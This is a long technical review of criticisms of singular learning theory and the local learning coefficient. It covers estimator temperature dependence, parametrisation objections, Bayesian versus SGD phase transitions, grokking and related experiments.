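Vaintrob gave two other examples in an earlier note, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. One concerns networks that learn modular addition with a squared-error loss. Physicists have analysed them with mean field theory, which replaces the interactions among many particles, or here neurons, with their average effect. To a first approximation, each neuron's input weights behave like an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The network's outputs are nearly right because the errors of many neurons average out.

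In this analysis, each neuron adds a fixed amount to the free energy. The total depends on how the whole population of neurons is distributed rather than on a basin around a singular point. Vaintrob reports that Langevin sampling experiments matched the predictions, which should hold until n is exponentially large in the number of neurons. Vaintrob also notes that the amount per neuron is an integral that need not be rational, while λ is always rational. No measurement could detect this difference, since every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The better evidence is that a theory without singularities predicted the sampling results.

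The low-rank example approximates a weight matrix W by a product of two thinner matrices, as engineers do to save computing resources when they fine-tune large models. Under squared error, the Bayesian solution depends only on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches inputs along its main directions. If all but the first k singular values are exactly zero, singular learning theory gives the correct free energy once n is much larger than 1/s_k², where s_k is the smallest nonzero singular value.

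In trained networks, however, most singular values fall off gradually. Vaintrob describes the i-th value as roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.5 and a largest value of 1, the thousandth is 0.03162 and the next is 0.03161, so there is no natural point at which to treat the rest as zero. Since n data points are enough to resolve a direction when s_i² exceeds 1/n, ten times as much data in this example resolves ten times as many directions, until the matrix has no more. According to Vaintrob, a model that sets the small values to zero gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

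Vaintrob finds this example the more damaging of the two, but the note omits most of the mathematics. It also gives two reasons the objection might fail. The few large singular values outside the power law might matter most, or factorising one matrix while freezing everything else might be a poor model of learning.

### Small changes destroy exact singularities

More data would not help if the loss is only close to a singular one. The loss w⁴ has a learning coefficient of 1/4, but adding 0.000001w² raises it to 1/2, because the quadratic term is larger than w⁴ close enough to zero. Vaintrob's earlier note makes the general point that singular losses have measure zero among all losses, so a random small change almost always removes the singularity. In modular addition, such changes come from the difference between a discrete Fourier transform and the continuous one in the idealised model.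 Watanabe's theorem applies to the true loss, whose coefficient can differ greatly from that of the idealised loss.

The same toy loss also suggests a reply. A sampler would return an estimate close to 1/4 from an inverse temperature nβ of 1,000 until nβ approached 10^12. Over that range, the nearby singular loss describes the measurement better than the true loss does. A singular loss can therefore be a good model of a nearly singular one, as long as the correction is much smaller than the terms that matter. The power-law matrix lacks that separation, because its singular values decrease gradually from large to small.

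Some degeneracy also remains however the data change, such as the freedom to rescale u and v in the network uvx. Vaintrob considers such freedoms, which physicists call gauge, small compared with the degeneracy that λ̂ measures in practice, but their relative size could differ between architectures.

### No setting of a language model is exactly true

Other critics question the Bayesian premise. On the usual reading, a prior over parameter settings gives each setting a probability of being the true distribution. Nobody believes that any setting of a language model gives exactly the right probabilities for all human text. A consistent Bayesian would therefore give the entire model a probability close to zero before seeing any data, which makes it odd to draw conclusions from how the posterior divides that probability among the settings.

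Defenders reply that Watanabe's theory also covers models that cannot represent the true distribution, and that the most interesting phase transitions happen in those models. The critics answer that a correct formula for the posterior doesn't make its premise believable. They would rather start from a hypothesis people might accept in advance, such as that some setting of the model's parameters will reach a loss below 1.1 on new data.

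This objection is weaker against a comparison of two basins of the same network, because the whole model's tiny prior probability multiplies both sides and cancels, so the trade-off between loss and volume is unchanged. It is stronger against using the free energy to explain why networks generalise well, since that requires a reason to think the prior suits the real world.

### Effective losses

A commenter on the learning-zero post suggested that proponents already had an account of what λ̂ measures at finite temperature. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) arranges the probability of each continuation given each context in a matrix, then uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into modes, which are patterns linking contexts to continuations. For simple modes made of two adjacent tokens, the singular value is the square root of the pair's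 probability, so rare pairs have small singular values. Dropping all modes with singular values below some cutoff gives an effective data distribution, and with it an effective loss.

Chen and Murfet prove that, under certain conditions, the estimator gives nearly the same answer for the true and the effective loss. Replacing one distribution with the other must change the gradient by less than some constant A, and the loss by less than some constant B, everywhere the sampler goes. Their bound on the difference between the two estimates is approximately

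nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

Here γ is the localisation strength, M is an upper bound on how sharply the loss curves, and Q is an upper bound on how steep it is. The experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, used nβ = 10 and γ = 300. If Q is 10 and M is 20, the bound becomes 10A + 20B, so the two estimates differ by less than 1 when A and B are both below about 0.03.

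The theorem also requires M to be less than γ/(nβ), which is 30 in these experiments. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers, but they cite a small image classifier whose largest curvature was about 150. The condition means that the pull toward the checkpoint is stronger than the curvature of the loss in every direction. A pull that strong lowers the estimate, as it did for the loss w². The proof covers only settings where the pull removes more than half of what each quadratic direction should contribute.

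Even so, the paper may help proponents, who need to explain why estimates look stable at checkpoints that are not minima of the true loss. Chen and Murfet suggest that the cutoff may be the reason, since such a checkpoint could be a minimum of the effective loss. Raising nβ lowers the cutoff, so λ̂ begins to include rarer patterns in the data.

Vaintrob liked the paper but thought it addressed a different problem, because it simplifies the training signal and then still looks for pure geometry. The learning-zero task supports this view. Its target contains no patterns to remove, so the effective loss and the true loss are the same, yet λ̂ still changes with n. The modes that cause this change belong to the functions the network can compute, and truncating the data doesn't remove them. The theorem also only compares two estimates, and doesn't show that either is close to the learning coefficient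 of the effective loss.

### The thermodynamic reading

Vaintrob proposes describing these measurements in terms from physics, such as free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity, whether or not a singularity causes them. Many of the field's results, including the work on susceptibilities and attention heads, already fit this approach. According to the earlier note, these results rely on general links between statistical physics and Bayesian learning, and would make sense in a network with no singularity.

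The mathematics supports treating λ̂ in this way. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, considers how the average of any quantity over sampled parameters changes with the inverse temperature β. The rate of change equals the covariance between that quantity and the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the data. This holds at every temperature, for regular and singular models alike. Applied to the loss, it gives

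change in λ̂ per unit of log(nβ) = λ̂ − (nβ)² × variance of the sampled loss

In Watanabe's limit λ̂ no longer depends on nβ, so the two terms on the right should cancel. If λ̂ were still growing as (log nβ)² at nβ = 1,000, the variance term would be only about 71 per cent of λ̂. Researchers could therefore use the samples they already have to check whether λ̂ has levelled off, although sampler errors would affect the variance too. Levelling off wouldn't prove there is a singularity, since λ̂ also levels off for the regular loss w². But if λ̂ were still changing, multiplying it by log n would give the wrong free energy.

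An earlier paper, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025), makes a stronger claim about another of Watanabe's quantities, the singular fluctuation. This quantity measures how much the log-probabilities of individual examples vary across the posterior, and it determines the gap between training and test loss. Plummer identifies it exactly with the curvature of the free energy as temperature changes, which physicists call specific heat. The proof treats the variance of a sum as the sum of the variances, but these are not equal in general. For the mean of a normal distribution, the variances of the individual terms add up to about 1, while the variance of their total is 1/2. The exact identity therefore fails, though the analogy with specific heat is still useful.

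Plummer's experiments show that temperature-dependent measurements can follow structure in small models. In a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to 200 points, the estimated fluctuation fell smoothly as β rose from 0.25 to 2, as did the uncertainty about how many points belonged to each component. In the later paper, Plummer trained a network with ten hidden units to imitate another network. As β increased, the effective number of active units fell, and a measure of its fluctuation peaked at an intermediate β. Plummer calls these experiments illustrative. All the models were singular by design, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of singularities from those of ordinary small curvatures.

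### What happens to the four claims

If Vaintrob is right, researchers can still use λ̂ to detect changes in the loss landscape. It still measures how much of the nearby parameter space has a loss close to the checkpoint's, so a change in λ̂ between two checkpoints still reflects a change in the landscape at that scale. Researchers need to keep nβ fixed, because under Vaintrob's quadratic law, raising it from a thousand to a million would make λ̂ four times as large even if the network stayed the same. Claims about location can still be made on the same terms, because refined coefficients and susceptibilities are also averages over sampled parameters.

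Identification loses little in practice, because it always needed evidence from interventions. It does lose its most ambitious theoretical support, the hope that each learned program corresponds to a singularity. Vaintrob speculates that a more modest version may hold, in which singularities matter within small parts of a network, such as the few frequencies it uses for modular addition. These singularities would become visible only after researchers had accounted for most of the other effects.

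Explanation is the claim most at risk, because it uses λ log n to predict when a learner should switch from one solution to another. In the earlier made-up example, a coefficient gap of 15 puts the switch at about 14,400 examples. Suppose instead that the gap measures 15 at that sample size after growing as (log n)². The accumulated penalty there is then only a third as large, and the switch comes at about 2,700 examples. A trade-off between loss and volume could still explain the timing, but researchers would have to calculate the penalty by measuring λ̂ across a range of temperatures and adding up the results.

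## The objection that geometry does not determine the computation

Even if researchers could measure the local learning coefficient exactly, resolving Vaintrob's doubts about λ̂, they would still have to show that its value reveals something about what the network computes. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the coefficient need not reveal this. It depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, and one can design that map so that a complicated function gets a low coefficient and a simple function a high one.

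Skalse was writing about why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, could fit those images in many ways that fail on new ones, but training usually produces a fit that works on new images too. Some expositions of singular learning theory suggested that degenerate regions dominate the posterior, that parameters in these regions implement simpler functions, and that simpler functions generalise better. Skalse accepts that degenerate regions dominate in the limit of infinite data, but denies that the functions they implement must be simpler.

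### The polynomial example

Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that can represent any polynomial up to degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The higher powers of x have more parameters than necessary. Skalse reasoned that parameters that compute x⁴ can therefore vary in more directions without changing the function, so the learner would be biased toward x⁴ over a simpler polynomial that fits the same data.

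The first version had a single training point at (0, 0). Murfet replied that many parameter settings also compute the zero function, and that he couldn't tell without more thought which function had the lower coefficient. Skalse moved the point to (1, 1), which both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit. When another commenter objected that the constant still had by far the lowest coefficient, Skalse agreed that the parameters were the wrong way round and changed the formula.

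Murfet's doubt was justified, because the learning coefficients λ in the formula above are equal. If the loss compares whole polynomials, it behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients. Each polynomial coefficient is a product of its own parameters and adds 1/2 to λ whether its correct value is zero or not, just as u²v² and w² both have λ = 1/2. Every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity m even slightly favours the constant 1, where it reaches 11, over x⁴, where it reaches only 7. If the loss compares the polynomials only at x = 1, λ is 1/2 at every solution.

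The general point survives, and Murfet granted it at once: some simple model can represent both the zero function and x² and give x² the lower coefficient. A model with one parameter w is enough to do this for x² and the constant 1:

f(x) = (1 − w)x² + w − w²(1 − w)

Suppose a model with one weight w computes x² at w = 0 and the constant 1 at w = 1. Both functions pass through (1, 1). If the model's squared error at that point is w⁴(1 − w)², the local learning coefficient λ is 1/4 for x² and 1/2 for the constant. With a uniform prior and weights exp(−n × loss), after 10,000 observations at x = 1 the posterior probability near x² is about 10 times that near the constant. More observations at x = 1 increase this ratio, even though the constant fits them as well as x² does.

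### The cost of refining a parameter

Murfet did not regard this as a defect in the theory. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, depends only on the function, apart from a constant set by the programming language. The learning coefficient describes how hard it is to represent a function with one particular model's parameters. Murfet reads it as the number of bits, λ, needed to refine a nearly correct parameter setting each time the tolerance is halved.

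In the one-parameter model, refining a setting near x² takes half as much information as refining one near the constant. The overall size of a basin does not affect this amount. Murfet points out that size affects only the part of the free energy that stays constant as n grows, so a low λ does not simply mean a wide basin.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* makes this reading precise. It proves that some two-part code, which describes the parameters and then the data given those parameters, has an extra length that depends on the LLC for large n. The length of the description depends on the model that sender and receiver already share, so a function with a short description in one architecture may need a long one in another.

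How closely this relative complexity follows program length is an open question. *From SLT to AIT* (2025) derives a bound for Bayesian learning similar to the classical one for learning over all programs. The learner's total prediction error is at most that of any chosen parameter setting, plus a small tolerance per example, plus the number of bits needed to specify the setting to that tolerance. The bound holds for finite data and doesn't require the inputs to come from one fixed distribution. But the post expresses doubt that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs, and its attempt to prove a close match for transformers that reason in text has not yet succeeded.

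There are reasons to expect some correlation between low λ and simplicity in neural networks. One commenter considered data generated by a network with three hidden units and a learner with four. The extra unit can take over part of another unit's contribution or contribute nothing, so the best settings are more degenerate than they would be if the data required all four. Another commenter described a ReLU network whose output consists of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the boundary between them can move along the line without changing the output. This freedom exists only where the function has become simpler. Skalse agreed that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but this depends on their parametrisation and does not follow from Watanabe's theorems.

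### Why networks generalise

Murfet separated two questions that the debate had conflated. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when the classical penalty of (d/2) log n seems to rule this out. He thinks the theory comes close to answering it, subject to questions about finite data, gradient descent and Watanabe's technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet said the available results were far from answering that, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

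What the theory offers on the second question is a reduction. For a single setting drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best available solution and ν is the singular fluctuation, the quantity that Plummer likened to specific heat. One can then ask why networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν. Skalse found the reduction relevant but preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly.

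Skalse had written that the theory "abstracts away" from the prior and this map. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ already depends on both, as well as on the true distribution. Both statements are defensible, because λ depends on the map but the theorem holds for every map that meets its conditions. Some of those maps generalise badly, so the theorem alone cannot explain what is special about networks.

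Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. The explanation is that simple functions occupy exponentially more of a network's parameter space than complex ones, and that training resembles random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data. A commenter answered that the mathematics behind the first claim gives only an upper limit on the share of parameter space that complex functions occupy. Any simply described map obeys that limit, including polynomial models that generalise poorly. To explain why networks succeed, one must also show that the simple functions that matter in practice occupy a large share of their parameter space.

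By the end of the exchange, Murfet and Skalse agreed on nearly all the technical points. Murfet accepted that informal writing about the theory had led some readers to believe it explained generalisation. He thought its value at that time lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse had already said in the original post that the theory might help with phase shifts.

### Counting settings without geometry

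An older objection is that the useful part of the theory needs no algebraic geometry. In *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023), Ege Erdil treats each network parameter as a number stored on a computer, so there are finitely many possible settings of the parameters. He then defines a function's complexity as minus the logarithm of the fraction of settings that compute it. Random sampling favours functions that have low loss and are computed by many settings, so it already favours simple functions if more settings compute them. A commenter added that this idea goes back to the 1990s.

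Part of the answer is that the volume definition of λ needs only calculus, while calculating its value takes algebraic geometry. Counting exact settings is no easier, because the count depends on how the computer rounds numbers.

The other part concerns what one counts. Take the model θ₁θ₂x with zero as the correct output. The parameter settings (0, 0) and (0, 1) compute the same function, so a measure of the function's complexity cannot distinguish them. The volume of nearly correct settings can, because it is concentrated around (0, 0), where the lines θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0 cross. Erdil replied that counting can reproduce this effect if one first treats nearly equal functions as the same, and asked why it matters which setting a learner ends up near when the function is the same.

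Low-loss settings also gather near the crossing only slowly as the loss threshold falls. With both parameters running from −1 to 1, the square within 0.1 of the crossing covers 1 per cent of the area. It holds about 42 per cent of the settings with θ₁²θ₂² below 10^(−6), and about 69 per cent of those below 10^(−12). Erdil's doubt that the infinite-data limit predicts much about real networks is therefore reasonable. Erdil's question about identical functions is easier to answer, at least for interpretability. Researchers who look for mechanisms already know the network's outputs and want to know how it computes them, which depends on the parameter setting.

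### From functions to mechanisms

The objection applies to mechanisms as well as to generalisation, as a small example shows. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two components, A and B, which multiply the input x by a and b respectively, and the correct output is 2x. If a = 2 and b = 0, A produces the entire output, and removing it reduces the output to zero. If a = 0 and b = 2, removing A changes nothing.

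Ablation immediately distinguishes these two mechanisms, but the coefficient λ is 1/2 for both. The loss depends only on a + b, so it has the same shape around both settings. If training slowly moved the computation from A to B while keeping the sum at 2, λ would stay constant. A steady coefficient therefore doesn't show that the mechanism has stayed the same.

Networks that compute the same function can also differ in their local geometry. A network that multiplies its input by w can compute exactly the same functions as one that multiplies it by w³, if w lies between −1 and 1 in both. When the correct output is always zero, both solve the task by multiplying by zero, but their losses are proportional to w² and w⁶, so λ is 1/2 in the first network and 1/6 in the second. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the LLC invariant under reparametrisation,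 but the proof by Lau and colleagues requires the reparametrisation to have a smooth inverse, and the inverse of cubing, the cube root, is not smooth at zero.

The parametrisation can also hide a singularity in the set of functions a network can represent. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies networks with polynomial activations, where this set has singular points, for example where branches meet. Graziani proves that at some of these points λ keeps its ordinary value d/2 instead of dropping as one would expect. Here d is the number of parameters minus those that the architecture's symmetries make redundant.

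Differences between parametrisations matter most when someone compares λ across architectures. The map from parameters to functions is fixed while a single network trains, so a change in λ during training cannot come from a change in that map. Many kinds of change in the solution can still cause it.

Proponents can also point to cases where λ distinguishes two mechanisms with identical outputs. Suppose a network takes a weighted sum of 100 independent inputs and multiplies it by a gate s, and the correct output is again zero. If the gate is open (s = 1) and all 100 weights are zero, changing any weight raises the loss, and λ is 50. If the gate is closed (s = 0) and the weights are not all zero, changing the gate raises the loss but changing the weights alone does not, and λ is 1/2.

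*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) develops this idea for noisy Turing machines. In the paper, a universal machine, which runs other machines' programs, misreads each entry of a program with some small probability. These probabilities form a continuous parameter space in which ordinary programs are points. Two programs that give the same answers can be at different singularities, with different values of λ.

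In this construction, the curvature of the loss around a program depends on how many single misreadings of each entry would make the answer wrong on each input. For a pair of entries, the curvature is, up to a constant, the product of their counts averaged over inputs. Murfet and Troiani calculate this for a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, run for two steps on six inputs. Only four of 30 directions have any curvature. One of the four changes the state that the machine enters when it has already accepted and reads an A, where an error obviously matters.

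Murfet and Troiani acknowledge how much this result depends on the construction. A different universal machine gives a different geometry. If the machine recognises part of a program and looks up the answer in a table instead of running that part, any structure in the skipped part disappears from the geometry. They write that most ways of making programs continuous would give no deep relation between geometry and internal structure, and that their contribution is one way that does. Nobody designed the weights of a transformer to give such a relation, so whether they do is an empirical question.

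### Values per component and per data distribution

A natural response is to collect more than one number, using refined LLCs to measure each component on each chosen data distribution. A table of these values can separate many mechanisms that have the same total LLC. Suppose component A multiplies positive inputs by a, component B multiplies negative inputs by b, and the network fits its data exactly. On positive inputs alone, A has a coefficient of 1/2 and B has zero, and on negative inputs the values are reversed, so the table correctly shows which component handles which inputs.

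It does not show what either component does with them. The values are the same whether A doubles its inputs or multiplies them by −3. To find that out, someone has to read the weights or test the component.

Extra measurements don't always show which component contributes to the output. In the earlier network, where A and B are added together, both components have a refined coefficient of 1/2 on any data with nonzero inputs, even when one of them contributes nothing. Susceptibilities don't distinguish the two settings either, because the loss depends only on a + b on any data, including data with new labels, and so the sampler behaves identically around both. Ablation does distinguish them because it sets a component's output to zero, which is far outside the neighbourhood that the sampler explores.

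Real networks offer more to measure than this linear one. Different inputs activate different units, and interactions between layers can give the loss different curvature at two parameter settings that compute the same function. Measuring more therefore makes coincidences less likely, but the two-component network shows that it cannot rule them out.

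## Whether a Bayesian theory describes networks trained by gradient descent

Murfet and Skalse were arguing about a learner that follows Bayes' rule, but neural networks don't learn that way. Watanabe's theorems describe how a posterior changes as the number of examples n grows. Training instead adjusts a single set of parameters step by step, usually with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves them at each step in a direction that lowers the loss on a small random batch of examples.

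On a fixed training set, the posterior doesn't change during training. In the earlier made-up example, basin B overtakes basin A at about 9,100 examples, so with 20,000 examples the posterior favours B throughout training. But a network that starts in A may take a long time to reach B, or never reach it, depending on the landscape between them. Language models are usually trained on new text at every step, so the number of examples does grow with training. Even then, SGD keeps only one parameter setting and doesn't compare it with the alternatives.

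### Two kinds of transition

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, distinguish two events that are both called phase transitions. A Bayesian transition from one region of parameter space to another happens at the sample size where the second region's free energy drops below the first's. A dynamical transition happens during a training run. The parameters stay for a while near one critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and then move to another without stopping at a third. The loss curve often shows a plateau, a drop and another plateau.

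Neither kind of transition, Bayesian or dynamical, has to accompany the other. Training may never move between the two regions of a Bayesian transition if they are far apart or the loss between them is high. Murfet and his co-authors propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training makes a dynamical transition, a Bayesian transition between the same two regions underlies it.

They also give a condition for this, which follows from the free energy formula. Suppose that the move lowers the loss by ΔL, raises λ by Δλ, and raises the terms that don't grow with n by Δc. The two free energies are equal when

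n ΔL = Δλ log n + Δc

If Δc is zero, this becomes n/log n = Δλ/ΔL, which has no solution unless λ rises. If λ fell along with the loss, the new region would have the lower free energy at every sample size, so the two free energies would never cross. Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis by estimating λ before and after a drop in the loss.

Passing this check is only weak evidence for a Bayesian explanation, because other theories also predict that complexity rises as the loss falls. In deep linear networks, for example, gradient descent learns one pattern after another, and the proof doesn't use a posterior.

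### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a network that Anthropic researchers designed in 2022 to study superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. Their version must reconstruct six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, after passing them through two hidden units. Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in the plane, and each output has a bias, for a total of 18 parameters.

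They proved that the loss has critical points where the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In a pentagon, five inputs have arrows and the network ignores the sixth, whereas a hexagon represents all six. The known critical points form 18 families, most of them variants of the square that differ in their biases. For three of the families, the theory gives exact values of λ:

| Arrangement | λ | Loss | Term from the prior |
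|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher than the plain pentagon's because the hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. With these values, the formula gives a Bayesian transition from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and found the transition between n = 600 and n = 700.

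That is close agreement for a theorem about infinite n. It depends considerably on the term from the prior, since λ and the loss alone would predict a transition at about 445. It also depends on the sampler having used the full squared error, as the losses in the table do. The paper's probability model uses half the squared error, which would move the predicted transition to near 1,320.

In their SGD experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting it near a square so that it would pass through high-loss critical points. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs made a transition. In a second set of 400 runs, started from posterior samples, the loss again levelled off at the values of known critical points. The runs showed eight kinds of transition in all. In each, the loss fell and λ̂ rose, although λ̂ was negative at some of the most degenerate points.

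The eight did not include the transition from pentagon to hexagon, which is the only Bayesian transition that the sampling clearly confirmed. It never occurred under SGD, though Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. From the values in the table, the posterior for 1,000 examples favours the hexagon over the plain pentagon by about 1,700 to 1.

Some SGD runs went from the plain pentagon to the one with a positive bias instead. At 1,000 examples, the plain pentagon is about 30 times more probable under the posterior. The pentagon with a positive bias overtakes it only at about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon is already far more probable than either. This still counts as a Bayesian antecedent, because the definition requires only that two regions swap order, even if neither is the most probable.

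Chen and colleagues conclude that six of the eight transitions have antecedents in this sense. The analysis of the other two was inconclusive because the predicted crossings come at small n, where slight changes in λ or the constant terms could remove them. A stricter test is whether a run makes its transitions in the order of their critical sample sizes, which requires each transition to lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The observed sequences fit this pattern. For example, the predicted crossing for the move from a square to a pentagon is at about 380 examples, and the crossing for the next move is at 1,600.

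In this model, the same critical points matter for both the posterior and SGD, but there is much weaker evidence that the two move between these points in the same way.

### A solution that appears and then fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for the same trade-off between loss and complexity in a larger network. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the eight entries of x plus noise. The weights, which the paper calls the task, stay the same within a sequence. The transformer has to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. All the training tasks come from a fixed pool of M.

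A network can solve this in two ways. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the weights from the pairs and works for any task. The memorising solution stores the M tasks and infers which one the sequence came from. It is more accurate than ridge regression on the training distribution for every finite M, but it fails on new tasks.

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply. Networks trained on at most 128 tasks ended up close to the memorising solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and later rose.

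The paper explains this with the free energy formula. For a very small pool, memorising should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so training should go straight to it. For a medium pool, memorising still has the lower loss but now has the higher λ, so training should reach ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. For a large pool, the difference in loss is so small and the difference in λ so large that training should end before this switch.

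The measurements partly support this. The loss advantage of memorising shrank as the pool grew. λ̂ for the memorising networks increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool sizes where the temporary solution began to appear. Above 32 tasks, however, λ̂ stopped increasing, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest the networks trained on larger pools may have approximated the memorising solution incompletely.

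The comparison is also indirect. λ depends on the data distribution, and the value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on a different distribution from the one used for the memorising networks. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ only at the end of training, so they did not measure the temporary solution itself. They used the formula for its qualitative predictions and did not calculate the step at which a network should switch.

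For large pools, the networks also departed from the Bayesian prediction. Memorising always has the lower loss, so a Bayesian learner would eventually adopt it for any finite pool, but the transformers above the threshold never moved away from ridge regression. They may have lacked capacity, trained for too short a time or lost the ability to change, or SGD may not follow the Bayesian rule here. Carroll and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they refer to a principle of "dynamic internal model selection" whose exact form nobody knows yet.

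### Grokking and the speed of transitions

Grokking is harder for the theory to explain. A network that groks fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later, often abruptly. The training loss is close to zero before and after the change, so little is left to trade against complexity. If the generalising solution has the lower λ, the leading terms of the free energy formula favour it at every sample size and don't explain the delay. Carroll and colleagues note that the trade-off in their paper doesn't cover such transitions, though the lower-order terms might.

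*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore uses λ only to predict which basin a Bayesian learner would prefer, and treats the timing of the switch as a matter of SGD's dynamics. It states that it does not equate sample size with training time. Its main experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 squaring units to add numbers modulo 53, with 100 random seeds. On average, λ̂, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data increased, while accuracy on the training data hardly changed.

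This fits a move from a more complex solution to a simpler one. But the trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of total curvature, rose and fell with λ̂ during the same period. The two diverged only after the network had learned to generalise, when λ̂ kept falling and the trace began to rise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that λ̂ provides any information about the transition itself beyond what ordinary curvature provides.

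The evidence that the generalising solution has the lower λ comes from the paper's measured curves, because its formulas do not establish this. For this network, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for the generalising one. These values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. The generalising value would also be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer units. It would fall below the entire memorising range only if the network used 35 units or fewer, yet in the experiments the final λ̂ kept growing in proportion to the network's width.

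A Bayesian account might also predict how long a transition takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) adapts the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to energy. The hypothesis is that the time a network takes to go from memorising to generalising depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two states.

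Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the possible sums, and 168 of the networks grokked. Among those 168, the logarithm of the waiting time had a negative slope against the free-energy difference, but the fit was poor. Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis. As written, however, the hypothesis makes the waiting time proportional to exp(β × free-energy difference), which implies a positive slope if β is positive. Leaving out the 332 networks that didn't grok could also distort the result, since some might have grokked with more training.

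A second test used 60 runs of the toy model of superposition. The slope was positive with one method of detecting transitions and negative with another, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

The comparison to chemistry has a more basic problem. In the Arrhenius law, a reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the energy difference between them doesn't determine. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but the barrier is so high that diamond doesn't turn into graphite on any human timescale. λ̂ and the loss at two checkpoints give no information about the barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

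### Theories of noisy gradient descent

A mathematical link between SGD and Bayesian learning would be more convincing than these comparisons. SGD's random batches add noise to its steps, and a process that combines downhill steps with noise can settle into a distribution like a posterior. Stephan Mandt and colleagues derived such a result in the 2010s, but they assumed that the loss near a minimum is a quadratic bowl, which excludes the degenerate minima that singular learning theory is about.

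Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to extend the link to degenerate minima. They compare the parameters late in training to a particle diffusing through a porous material, such as water seeping through soil. In open space, a randomly moving particle's typical distance from its starting point grows as the square root of time. In a porous material it grows more slowly, as t^a with a below 1/2, because the particle keeps meeting dead ends and narrow passages. In their theory,

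a = d_s/(2λ)

Here λ describes how much low-loss volume is available, and the spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly SGD spreads through it.

From this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive the distribution that SGD settles into locally. The probability of a parameter setting is proportional to exp(−loss/D), where D is a diffusion coefficient that depends on λ. With m training examples, the Bayesian likelihood is proportional to exp(−m × loss). The two differ only in temperature, so raising the SGD distribution to the power mD gives the likelihood. They call the SGD distribution a tempered version of the posterior.

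Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the result by training many small networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points, then comparing the solutions with samples from SGLD, which approximated the posterior. Before tempering, SGD put too much weight on one cluster of solutions. After tempering, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where zero means a perfect match. But tempering requires a length scale, and they chose its value according to how well the theoretical SGD distribution fitted the observed one. The match therefore shows that some temperature reconciles the two distributions on this problem, but not that the theory could have predicted that temperature.

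The tests on larger networks provide less evidence about λ than they appear to. The theory predicts that d_s is at most λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker checked this in several language and vision models, but they calculated d_s by multiplying the measured a by 2λ̂, so the inequality holds whenever a is at most 1/2, whatever λ̂ is. For a language model with a million parameters, a was 0.33 and λ̂ was 32, which gives a d_s of about 21. If λ̂ had been 320, d_s would have been about 210, which is still below λ̂. The data do show that the parameters move more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, but not that λ is the reason.

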